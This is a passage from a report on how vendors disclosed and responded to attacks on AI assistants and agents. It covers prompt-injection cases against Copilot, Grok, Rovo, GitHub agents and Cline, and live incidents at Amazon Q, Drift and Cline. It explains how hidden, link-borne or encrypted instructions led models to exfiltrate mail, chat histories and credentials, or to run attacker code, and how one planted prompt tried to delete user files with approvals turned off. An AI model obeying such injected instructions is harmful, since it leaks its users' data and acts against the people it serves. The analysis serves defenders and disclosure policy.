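SearchLeak required the victim to click a link to a real Microsoft address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated text in the link as a request from the user and searched the victim's mail. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the stolen data. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already fetched the image. As in EchoLeak, the request went out through a permitted Microsoft service, in this case Bing's image search.

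Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever review Microsoft made after EchoLeak, Bing could still pass data to an outsider a year later. Varonis, a data security company, had also found the link weakness in the personal version of Copilot in January 2026, and its researchers were surprised that it worked in the business version too.

The severity ratings for SearchLeak vary even more than those for EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale, as The Next Web reported, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the low score to the click that the attack requires. NVD assumed that the attack required no action from the victim and scored it 7.5, the same as it had scored EchoLeak. Microsoft's assumption fits Varonis's description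 better. A deployer who relied on NVD's scores would not see that SearchLeak requires a click and EchoLeak doesn't.

It is also unclear how long Microsoft took to fix SearchLeak, because Varonis does not give the date of its report. Microsoft reserved the flaw's CVE number on 30 April 2026, according to OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but it may not have known of the flaw by then. It reserved the number for another Copilot flaw about a thousandth of a second later, according to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), so it was probably reserving a batch of numbers for future use.

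Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter cannot read the instructions because it does not decrypt them. Grok decrypts them in its code execution environment and then treats the result as more trustworthy than ordinary text from the page. It follows the instructions and sends the user's chat history to the attacker.

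Adversa, which sells security testing for AI, told xAI about the flaw in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The same technique got Google's Gemini to produce content it normally refuses, though much less often by August than in June. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the xAI flaw allows data theft and the Gemini result is closer to a jailbreak. The change in Gemini suggests that a vendor could reduce the technique's success within a few months, even without stopping it completely.

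RovoBlast also began with a link that contained a request. Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, ran the request with the victim's permissions, collected internal data and sent it to an outside server. Atlassian took 63 days to accept the report and another 183 to deploy a fix, according to *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* by the finder, who goes by loacker. Atlassian paid $6,000 for the report.

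The novelty of AI flaws is a weaker excuse for this delay than for EchoLeak's, because Atlassian could fix the flaw without making the model harder to mislead. It stopped links from inserting requests that Rovo would run automatically. Atlassian may have had to preserve other features that used such links, but it has not publicly explained the delay. Its summary of the report reads "Information Disclosure Vulnerability in Rovo", so customers cannot learn from it whether anyone searched for earlier attacks.

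In May 2026, while Atlassian was still working on RovoBlast, another security company, PromptArmor, found a different way to make Rovo leak the same kind of data. PromptArmor hid instructions in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked Rovo to organise tasks, Rovo sent internal information to an outside address. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that this worked even when an administrator had switched off Rovo's web search. Atlassian gave PromptArmor a case number within two days. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, then published on 5 August, saying there had been no further communication.

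It is unclear whether the July fix for RovoBlast affected PromptArmor's attack. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for that attack and had found no CVE for either flaw. An administrator who heard only that Atlassian had fixed RovoBlast might have wrongly concluded that Rovo was safe.

### Bounties without advisories

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid for reports of a flaw in their AI agents but issued no CVE or public advisory for it. The flaw affected agents that work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Outsiders can propose a change or report a problem, and a project can have an agent respond automatically. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, the security researcher Aonan Guan (2026) shows that instructions in such a proposal or report could make the agent reveal the project's passwords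 and access keys. Guan found the flaw in an Anthropic product, then tested products from Google and GitHub with researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

| Product | Reported | Bounty | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100 in November 2025 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 in January 2026 | Added protective instructions for the model |
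| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | $500 in March 2026 | Accounts differ |

Most of these dates come from the timeline in BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a repost of Guan's findings.

Anthropic's product checks proposed code changes for security flaws. After the first report, the company asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. Anthropic then raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, but paid only $100. It blocked the command Guan had used, but left the agent with other powerful tools. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan believes an altered attack would still work, but did not try to fully bypass the fix.

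Anthropic warns in its documentation that the product is not hardened against prompt injection and "should only be used to review trusted PRs", meaning proposed changes from trusted people. It also recommends a setting that requires a maintainer's approval before the agent runs on an outsider's proposal. This advice is useful, but someone who had already installed the product would have little reason to reread the documentation.

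Google accepted the report and added instructions for its model to be more careful. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent could still use the same tools. The change may make the attack less reliable, but it does not limit what the model can do if the attack succeeds.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's own code to show that the designers had tried to prevent this kind of theft. BestHub's timeline mentions a fix on 4 March, whereas GitHub's reply, which Guan quotes, describes an architectural limitation that the company was "actively exploring ways to further restrict". GitHub may have changed something, but it did not say in that reply that it had removed the flaw.

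None of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory by 15 April 2026, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). They did not answer Lyons's questions, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they and other vendors have written elsewhere.

The usual argument against an advisory is that customers have nothing to install. When a vendor has already fixed a hosted product, an alarming notice may lead thousands of security teams to investigate a problem that no longer exists. A CVE is also less useful for a product without visible version numbers. GitHub's reply suggests another argument, that the behaviour is a known design limitation, which may seem to belong in general documentation rather than in a notice about a particular bug. And if a fix is only partial, an advisory could help attackers find something that still works.

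The first argument does not apply to all of these products, because projects run the Anthropic and Google agents in their own automated workflows and can pin them to a particular version. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never learn of the flaw without an advisory. Security scanners cannot flag a flaw that has no CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

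Deployers may also have work to do after a vendor has fixed its side. A stolen access key still works until someone replaces it. In the attack on Anthropic's agent, the attacker could afterwards give the proposal an innocent title and delete the agent's message. A copy of the stolen keys might remain in a log that project members seldom read, but they would know to search it only if someone told them there was something to look for.

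Not every project that used these agents was vulnerable. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to automated jobs that outsiders trigger from their own copies of a project, so the risk was greatest for projects that had relaxed this rule. An advisory could have prompted those projects to check their settings and reassured the others.

Microsoft issued an advisory for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install. According to heise online, it did so purely for transparency. The CVE programme has a label for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services, and Microsoft has used it for other Copilot flaws, including one in October 2025 that GCVE lists.

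These records contain little detail, however. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, the October flaw and one from May 2026 all have the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". EchoLeak's description is a single sentence stating that an attacker could disclose information over a network, which a deployer cannot use to search a log. Varonis gave more practical help by telling security teams what suspicious SearchLeak links would look like. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft* (2026) then passed on a warning that ordinary link filters might miss the attack because the links led to a Microsoft site.

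The vendors' argument is reasonable for a flaw in a hosted product if the vendor has completely fixed it, searched its records and contacted anyone affected. Even then, a short public statement would take little effort and let customers ask questions. The argument is much weaker when customers run part of the product, hold keys that an attacker might have copied, or control a setting that reduces the risk. All of these applied to at least one of the agents Guan tested.

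### When to publish an unfixed flaw

Adversa and PromptArmor published flaws that, as far as they knew, could still be exploited. PromptArmor waited 74 days after reporting its flaw to the vendor, and Adversa waited between 51 and 80, depending on which day in June it made its report. Both waits were longer than the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows but shorter than Project Zero's traditional 90.

PromptArmor had a strong case for publishing, apart from any deadline, because administrators could act on its warning. They could restrict which people and apps used Rovo, or disconnect its most sensitive sources. They also learned that data could still leave with web search switched off. Atlassian's documentation did not make this clear, so a careful administrator might otherwise have relied on that switch.

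Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) notes that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. They can block its features in supported apps, but on a site with several Jira-family apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as one of those apps still has Rovo enabled. Even this partial control is much better than none for a company that keeps passwords or legal documents in Confluence.

Adversa's case is less clear. Its main remedies, such as blocking tool calls that depend on text from a web page, are for people who build agents. Ordinary Grok users cannot make those changes. They can avoid asking it to summarise unfamiliar pages, but few are likely to read a security company's blog. Publication may still have helped other vendors test their products, and it put pressure on xAI.

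Adversa withheld the text of its working attack, which made copying it harder, but described the technique in some detail, including the type of encryption. For a flaw like this, the idea may be more useful to an attacker than the exact text, because a competent programmer could probably reconstruct much of the rest. Adversa could have published a shorter notice warning people that Grok might leak their chats after reading a malicious page, without explaining how the instructions got past the filters. Other vendors would have learned less from that notice, so Adversa would have had to contact them separately.

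Keeping a flaw secret protects users less when other people are likely to find it. Two companies independently made Rovo leak data, by different routes, within about seven months. The dozen earlier products Willison listed also suggest that any attacker interested in AI assistants already knew what to try. EchoLeak needed an unusual combination of weaknesses, so an embargo probably protected Copilot's users better than it protected Rovo's.

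A 90-day deadline for RovoBlast would have expired on 2 February 2026, more than five months before the fix. If loacker had published then, attackers could have used the link against any Rovo customer until Atlassian responded. But a deadline might have led Atlassian to fix the flaw sooner, as Project Zero's experience suggests. Atlassian had accepted the report and paid for it by that date, so it could not have argued that it was still trying to confirm the flaw. A reasonable compromise would have been to publish a warning without the link and advise customers to keep sensitive data where Rovo could not access it.

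Publishing an unfixed flaw is therefore easiest to defend when the vendor has had a fair chance to respond but has offered neither a fix nor a credible date for one, and when users can act on the warning. The finder should also leave out the details an attacker would find hardest to work out. Waiting a few more weeks is usually better for users if they cannot protect themselves, the vendor is making real progress, and there is no sign of attacks.

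### How the published cases mislead

Most of the flaws in this section were found by security companies that sell protection for AI systems or company data, and these companies benefit from alarming results. Aim, for example, ends its account of EchoLeak by recommending its own product. Vendors confirmed most of the flaws, so there is little reason to think the companies invented them. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect which flaws they publish and how they describe the danger. Phrases like "zero-click" and "almost non-existent" guardrails attract more attention than a report of an attack that works occasionally under particular settings.

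Unsuccessful research rarely becomes a case report. If ten teams spend three months on an assistant and only one finds a way to steal data, readers will probably hear only from that team. Published cases can therefore prove that an attack is possible, but not how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

Other flaws remain unpublished because a vendor rejected the report, fixed the problem quietly or refused permission to publish. Google's AI bounty received far more reports in its first year than the few cases described here. Some of the unpublished reports were surely mistaken or trivial. Others may describe serious flaws that are still under embargo, and these are especially likely to involve slow fixes. Some delays may therefore be longer than the five months for EchoLeak and eight for RovoBlast.

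These cases also can't show that attacks on AI assistants are rare, because they include only flaws that a researcher reported before any attack was known. If an attacker had found EchoLeak first and used it carefully, Copilot would not have mentioned the malicious email, the data would have left through a Microsoft service, and there might have been no case report.

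## Case reports of how vendors and security teams responded to live attacks on AI products

Enough records survive from attacks on three AI products to reconstruct how people responded. Attackers tampered with Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025, stole access tokens from the Drift chat agent that August, and published an unauthorised version of the Cline coding agent in February 2026. Only the Cline attack involved misleading a model.

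### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, and a service called CodeBuild automatically builds and tests changes that outsiders propose. AWS (2025) found that malicious code in a proposed change could copy CodeBuild's access token from memory during this process. The token for the extension's repository allowed anyone who held it to change the code without approval.

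Most of the times below come from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which draws on public records of GitHub activity.

| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker adds a file containing a malicious prompt |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script to include that file in releases |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 with the malicious code |
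| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverses the change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without the malicious code |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the tampering |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes a security bulletin |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS revises the bulletin and explains how the attacker got the token |

The added code tried to start Amazon Q's command-line program with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and with the usual approval requests for risky actions turned off. The altered script fetched this code only for production releases, so AWS's tests would not have included it. A syntax error stopped the code from working.

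AWS has not said when it learned of the attack, but it must have known by the evening of 18 July. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had privately reported the weakness in CodeBuild, and AWS found while investigating that an attacker had already used the technique. Without this coordinated disclosure, AWS might have noticed the attack much later.

AWS replaced the token and released a clean version less than five hours after removing the code from the repository. But it did not tell users why they should update, and anyone still running 1.84.0 had no warning for more than four days. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker said the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". McLaughlin, writing for The Information, reports that the attacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and concludes that Amazon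 failed this test.

AWS's first public statements also understated what had happened. As first published, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) described an attempted code change that had not affected end users. A spokesperson presented the update to 1.85 as an added precaution, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code and told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including versions that other developers had derived from it. (AWSInsider dates the bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's own page gives 23 July, after the press report.)

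The fault was in the build system and the token's permissions. The model never received the prompt. If it had, its resistance to prompt injection might not have helped much, because the prompt would have come from the program that started the model and not from an untrusted source such as an email or web page.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some connected it to their email. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password.

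According to the investigation summaries in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

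Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift on its website, gives the most exact record. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and spent several sessions learning how the company organised its data. At 11:11:56 on 17 August, the attacker began exporting the text of customer support cases, and finished in just over three minutes. The attacker deleted the record of the export 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed it from other logs.

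Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. In a notice that day, Salesloft mentioned a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Nobody told Cloudflare it was affected until 23 August.

The tokens no longer worked by then, but the delay still mattered because the attacker was searching the stolen text for other passwords and keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen cases and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse. It told affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

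Salesloft initially told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a few Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. By then, an administrator who had promptly followed Salesloft's advice to reconnect Drift would have given it a new token.

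Some customers investigated without waiting for the vendor. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected but checked its systems and found one exposed email account.

According to Salesforce Ben, Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would take Drift offline. It did so on 5 September at 10:00 UTC and restored the core chat service on 16 September. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. The attacker may therefore have kept some access to Drift's systems for two weeks after the revocation.

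SecurityWeek reported that Salesloft traced the attack to its compromised GitHub account, not to a weakness in Drift. None of the investigators describe anyone giving the model deceptive input. The theft was serious because Drift, a website chat agent, held tokens that could export all of a company's support cases.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line tool. The command-line version comes from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a Claude model to sort issues, or problem reports, on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the model could run commands on the machine that processed the issue.

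In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains how instructions in an issue's title could make the model run an attacker's code. That code could alter stored files that Cline's nightly release job reused, and use them to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. The model followed the instructions in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's developers add the issue-sorting model |
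| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends three more messages and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January, 03:51 | An attacker files an issue containing a prompt injection |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work |
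| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that nobody dealt with the report until Khan published it, 39 days after sending it. The attack began 12 days before publication, so the attacker could not have learned the method from the published report. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found the malicious issue in archived GitHub records, with wording copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of Cline's repository, and confirmed to Bargury that the copy had stayed public until recently.

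The embargo had therefore leaked almost as soon as it began. Bargury considers it very likely that the person who filed the issue also published version 2.3.0, but the evidence is circumstantial. Public disclosure probably helped users on balance, because it prompted Cline to replace the credentials for its editor extension, which had millions of installations, before anyone used them to release a malicious update.

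For npm, however, Cline's staff deleted the wrong token. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous warning, they replied that the old tokens no longer worked and that users did not need to do anything. They had also checked every release since December and found nothing suspicious, but that check could not detect whether an attacker held a working token they had not yet used.

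Version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because the package did not start OpenClaw's background service. The actual harm was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, but Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating, since the same access could have delivered real malware.

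In this case, the model followed an outsider's instructions, its permissions let it run commands, and the release job trusted files that a less secure job could change. Fixing either of the last two problems would have protected the publishing credentials, even if the model remained easy to mislead.

### The order of a response

The three cases suggest an order for responding to a live attack, though some steps can overlap. Staff first confirm the attack from logs to learn whom it affects and whether it is continuing. Salesloft told customers to suspect any successful Drift connection from an IP address that Drift did not own. If an attacker may have misled a model, the logs also need to record what the model read and which tools it used. Otherwise, staff may see that data left the system but not find the text that caused it.

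Vendors and security teams should not wait for a complete account of an attack before acting. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an attacker's AI agent used two previously unknown flaws to take control of a server at DIVD, a vulnerability disclosure group. The agent attacked ordinary software rather than an AI product, but when an intrusion takes seconds, human responders can only limit what happens afterward.

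The quickest way to limit the damage from a live attack is usually to disable the affected tool or connector, which works even if nobody yet understands the attack. Cline, for example, removed its issue-sorting model. Salesforce disconnected Drift and later every other Salesloft product, although investigators had found no misuse of the others. This disrupted sales teams until 7 September, but Salesforce could reverse it, unlike the theft of data.

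Staff then revoke any credentials that the attacker might have copied. If they issue new ones before closing the attacker's way in, the attacker may steal those too. Asking customers to reconnect Drift on 20 August carried this risk. Staff should also check that the old credentials no longer work, a rule Cline adopted after its mistake.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave helps most when an attacker has many ways to mislead a model but few ways to get information out. In EchoLeak, Microsoft could close the path through Teams without making Copilot immune to malicious emails. In the Drift attack, data left through Salesforce's normal export function, so revoking the tokens closed that route. Cloudflare recommends restricting each connection to known IP addresses, which would make a stolen token harder to use from elsewhere.

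A temporary filter helps only if the attack depends on text that reaches a model, so it would not have stopped the theft of Drift's tokens. Cline could have filtered issue titles, but an attacker could reword a title to get past the filter, so removing a convenience feature was safer. Filters are more useful when switching off the feature would disable the whole product, and the laboratory tests suggest that even a partial filter can gain time for a better fix.

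Responders then need to look for variants of the flaw and for earlier victims. AWS found that the attacker had used the CodeBuild technique against a second repository, which holds its .NET software kit. But on 25 August 2025, a month after AWS's bulletins, the security company Wiz reported a different weakness in CodeBuild's settings. The weakness could have given attackers control of AWS's own repositories, according to The Hacker News (2026), and AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that it affected four of them. A search for the first technique alone could easily have missed it. AWS might have found it sooner by checking every way an outsider could gain write access through CodeBuild.

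The search for victims should go back to when the flaw first appeared, not to when someone reported it. Cline did this by checking its releases from 21 December onwards.

A notice should give recipients something they can do or check. Cloudflare told customers to replace any password or key they had put in a support request, and published the attacker's internet addresses so that other companies could search their logs. In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers only to reconnect Drift and did not tell them to look for stolen data. A company can send a notice before it finishes investigating if the notice separates what staff know from what they are still checking.

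Finally, the vendor permanently narrows the permissions that made the attack possible. Cline now publishes to npm through a system that needs no long-lived tokens, and it plans to give any future automation of this kind read-only access. AWS advises CodeBuild customers not to automatically build code proposed by untrusted contributors. These changes limit future attacks that use different wording or a different entry point, so they are worth making even if the original flaw is gone.

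### What the vendor and the deployer can each do

| Case | Only the vendor could | A deployer could, without the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Replace the build token and withdraw version 1.84.0 | Remove 1.84.0 and check for derived copies |
| Drift | Secure Drift's own systems and replace its central client keys | Disconnect Drift, replace API keys and search its own logs |
| Cline | Remove the vulnerable jobs and revoke the publishing tokens | Turn off automatic updates and stay on a known version |

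Deployers depended on the vendor to remove the cause, but they could reduce their exposure as soon as they knew about it. Khan's February post advised Cline users to turn off automatic updates until the company confirmed its credentials were safe. Anyone who kept following this advice for the command-line tool would have avoided version 2.3.0, even though Cline had told Khan that users did not need to act.

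Vendors and deployers sometimes have to replace different credentials for the same product. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Salesloft asked these customers to revoke the keys within each service. A customer who heard only that Salesloft had revoked the tokens might not have realised that they still had to revoke their API keys.

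Platforms that hold the data can also act without the product's vendor. Salesforce disconnected Drift for all its customers, and Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection and disabled Drift's link to Google Workspace. A company that cannot get an answer from an AI vendor may therefore get help from the provider of its mailbox or database.

A deployer can act alone only if it knows in advance what each assistant can access. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced its risk. It replaced all Drift-related secrets and asked its suppliers whether the attack had affected them. One supplier still had not confirmed whether it was affected when Sophos published its advisory on 3 September.

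### Silence or an early warning

Whether a vendor should warn users before it has a fix depends partly on how quickly the fix will reach them.

Suppose two AI products have 100,000 users each, and an attacker compromises one in every thousand exposed users per day. Both vendors release a fix after two days. One product is hosted, so its fix protects everyone immediately. The other is an installed extension, and the share of its users still on the old version falls steadily from 100% to 10% over the three weeks after release.

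An immediate warning leads 30% of users to switch the product off until they have the fix. If the warning contains useful technical details, copycats double the number of attacks from the second day. If the extension's vendor stays silent, copycats can still compare the old and new versions, and they double the number of attacks from one day after the release. They can't make this comparison with the hosted product.

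| Expected victims | Silence | Warning with details that help copycats | Warning without such details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product, until the fix | 200 | 210 | 140 |
| Installed extension, until three weeks after the fix | about 2,410 | about 1,830 | about 1,690 |

If the vendor of the hosted product stays silent, there are 100 victims a day for two days. A detailed warning leaves 70,000 people exposed, with 70 victims on the first day and 140 on the second. The totals are almost the same, so staying silent for two days can be reasonable if the vendor is confident about the fix. It still has to tell the 200 victims afterwards, because they may need to replace passwords or check for stolen data.

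For the extension, an average of 55% of users remain exposed during the three weeks after the release. Even without copycats, that means 0.55 × 100 × 21, or 1,155 victims, on top of the 200 before the release. Silence delays the copycats by only two days, so an early warning reduces the total even if it helps copycats start sooner. If the warning also led users to update faster, leaving only 10% on the old version after one week, the total would fall to about 945.

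A warning issued before a fix is available reduces the daily number of victims only when (1 − *s*) × *m* is less than 1, where *s* is the share of users who protect themselves and *m* is the factor by which the warning multiplies attacks. If attacks double, more than half the users have to protect themselves. That is a lot to expect of ordinary users, but a large company's administrator can disconnect an assistant for every employee at once. Leaving technical details out of the warning also keeps *m* closer to 1.

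Silence was harder to justify in the Amazon Q and Drift cases because the vendors had already revoked the stolen credentials. Copycats could not have used them, and the attackers would soon have noticed that they had lost access. A prompt explanation would have added little risk, and users would have known to remove the malicious version or replace the keys in their stolen data.

AWS made no announcement for more than four days after releasing the clean version, and Salesloft took three days to notify Cloudflare. The seven-day rules that some finders follow would have allowed both delays. A week is therefore better treated as a maximum than as a target, particularly when users can act immediately.

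### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that sell in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. This duty began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but the Act's full technical requirements do not apply until December 2027.

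A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, and for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notification, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. A partial filter against a prompt injection could count as a mitigation and start the 14 days, even though the underlying weakness remains.

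The reports go simultaneously to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). They do not automatically become public. The national team normally passes a report on to its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission allows it to delay this on security grounds in exceptional circumstances. Article 14 separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours.

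According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, so EchoLeak would not have qualified if Microsoft was right that nobody had exploited it. The definition of a severe incident is wider and includes events that have led or could lead to malicious code in a product.

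The tampering with Amazon Q would probably have met that second definition if the rules had applied in 2025. AWS knew of the malicious code by 23:21 UTC on 18 July. It would have had to send an early warning by the same time on 19 July and a fuller notification by 21 July, both before the first press report.

The rules apply to hosted AI services only in part. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software placed on the EU market. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore covers an installed coding extension, as well as the manufacturer's server software if the extension depends on it. The same reasoning should apply to an assistant's phone or desktop app.

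An assistant that people use only through a web browser is generally a service and not a product under the Act, though other EU security rules may apply to its provider. A vendor might therefore have to report an attack on its phone app within 24 hours, but have no such duty under the Act for a similar attack on its web-only assistant. Drift is harder to classify because it ran on Salesloft's servers but customers added a piece of its code to their own websites.

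## How AI-assisted bug finding has shortened the time a flaw stays secret

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Language models have shortened that time, because they can search code for flaws and work out what a patch fixes. In 2026, a group of companies and maintainers spent more than two months secretly preparing fixes for two flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers call the two flaws PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619).

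Researchers used AI to find PHP2Shell, but it does not involve an AI product. Both flaws are conventional bugs that programmers could repair, so the case should be a favorable test of quiet coordination.

### Two months of preparation

The flaws let a stranger run code on some web servers without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-109618 arises when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a moment when PHP may leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. With CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request may use.

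A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had reported. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this a structural failure.

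On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. The researcher had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The cloud security company Wiz, which also found both flaws independently, reported more attack methods on 24 August.

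Developers then had to repair every place in PHP where the mistake occurred, because missing one would have meant another release. They also had to get the repair to users. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes source code, but most servers run packages that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others build from it, so those distributors needed the patch in advance. The developers also helped prepare fixes for versions they no longer support, and worked with firewall vendors such as Cloudflare on rules to block attacks on servers that had not yet been updated.

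Krazit (2026) points out in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that all this had to stay secret because current models can produce exploits for new flaws so quickly. The companies wanted patches to be available when the news came out.

### The leak

The plan held until 20 October, two days before the intended release, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies kept spreading after the company deleted it. The Foundation examined several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked. It moved the release forward by one day, to 21 October, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

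A CVE number alone gives an attacker very little to work with. Still, The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months before the leak, advises projects to announce only the date of a security release, since vague teasers "invite people to go looking". A model can now do much of that looking, which makes the advice more important and weakens Project Zero's older argument that such hints give attackers little help.

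Chainguard, one of the distributors with early access, then published software images containing the fix more than six hours before the coordinated release. Attackers could compare these images with the old ones while nearly every other PHP user was still waiting for the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, later argued that reports of exploits justified publishing early. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) replies that those reports do not hold up.

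Lorenc's argument would be stronger if attacks had already begun, because an embargo would then have lost most of its purpose. Even so, Chainguard's release protected only people who used its images. An early advisory recommending temporary settings changes would have helped everyone and given attackers less to study than a finished patch.

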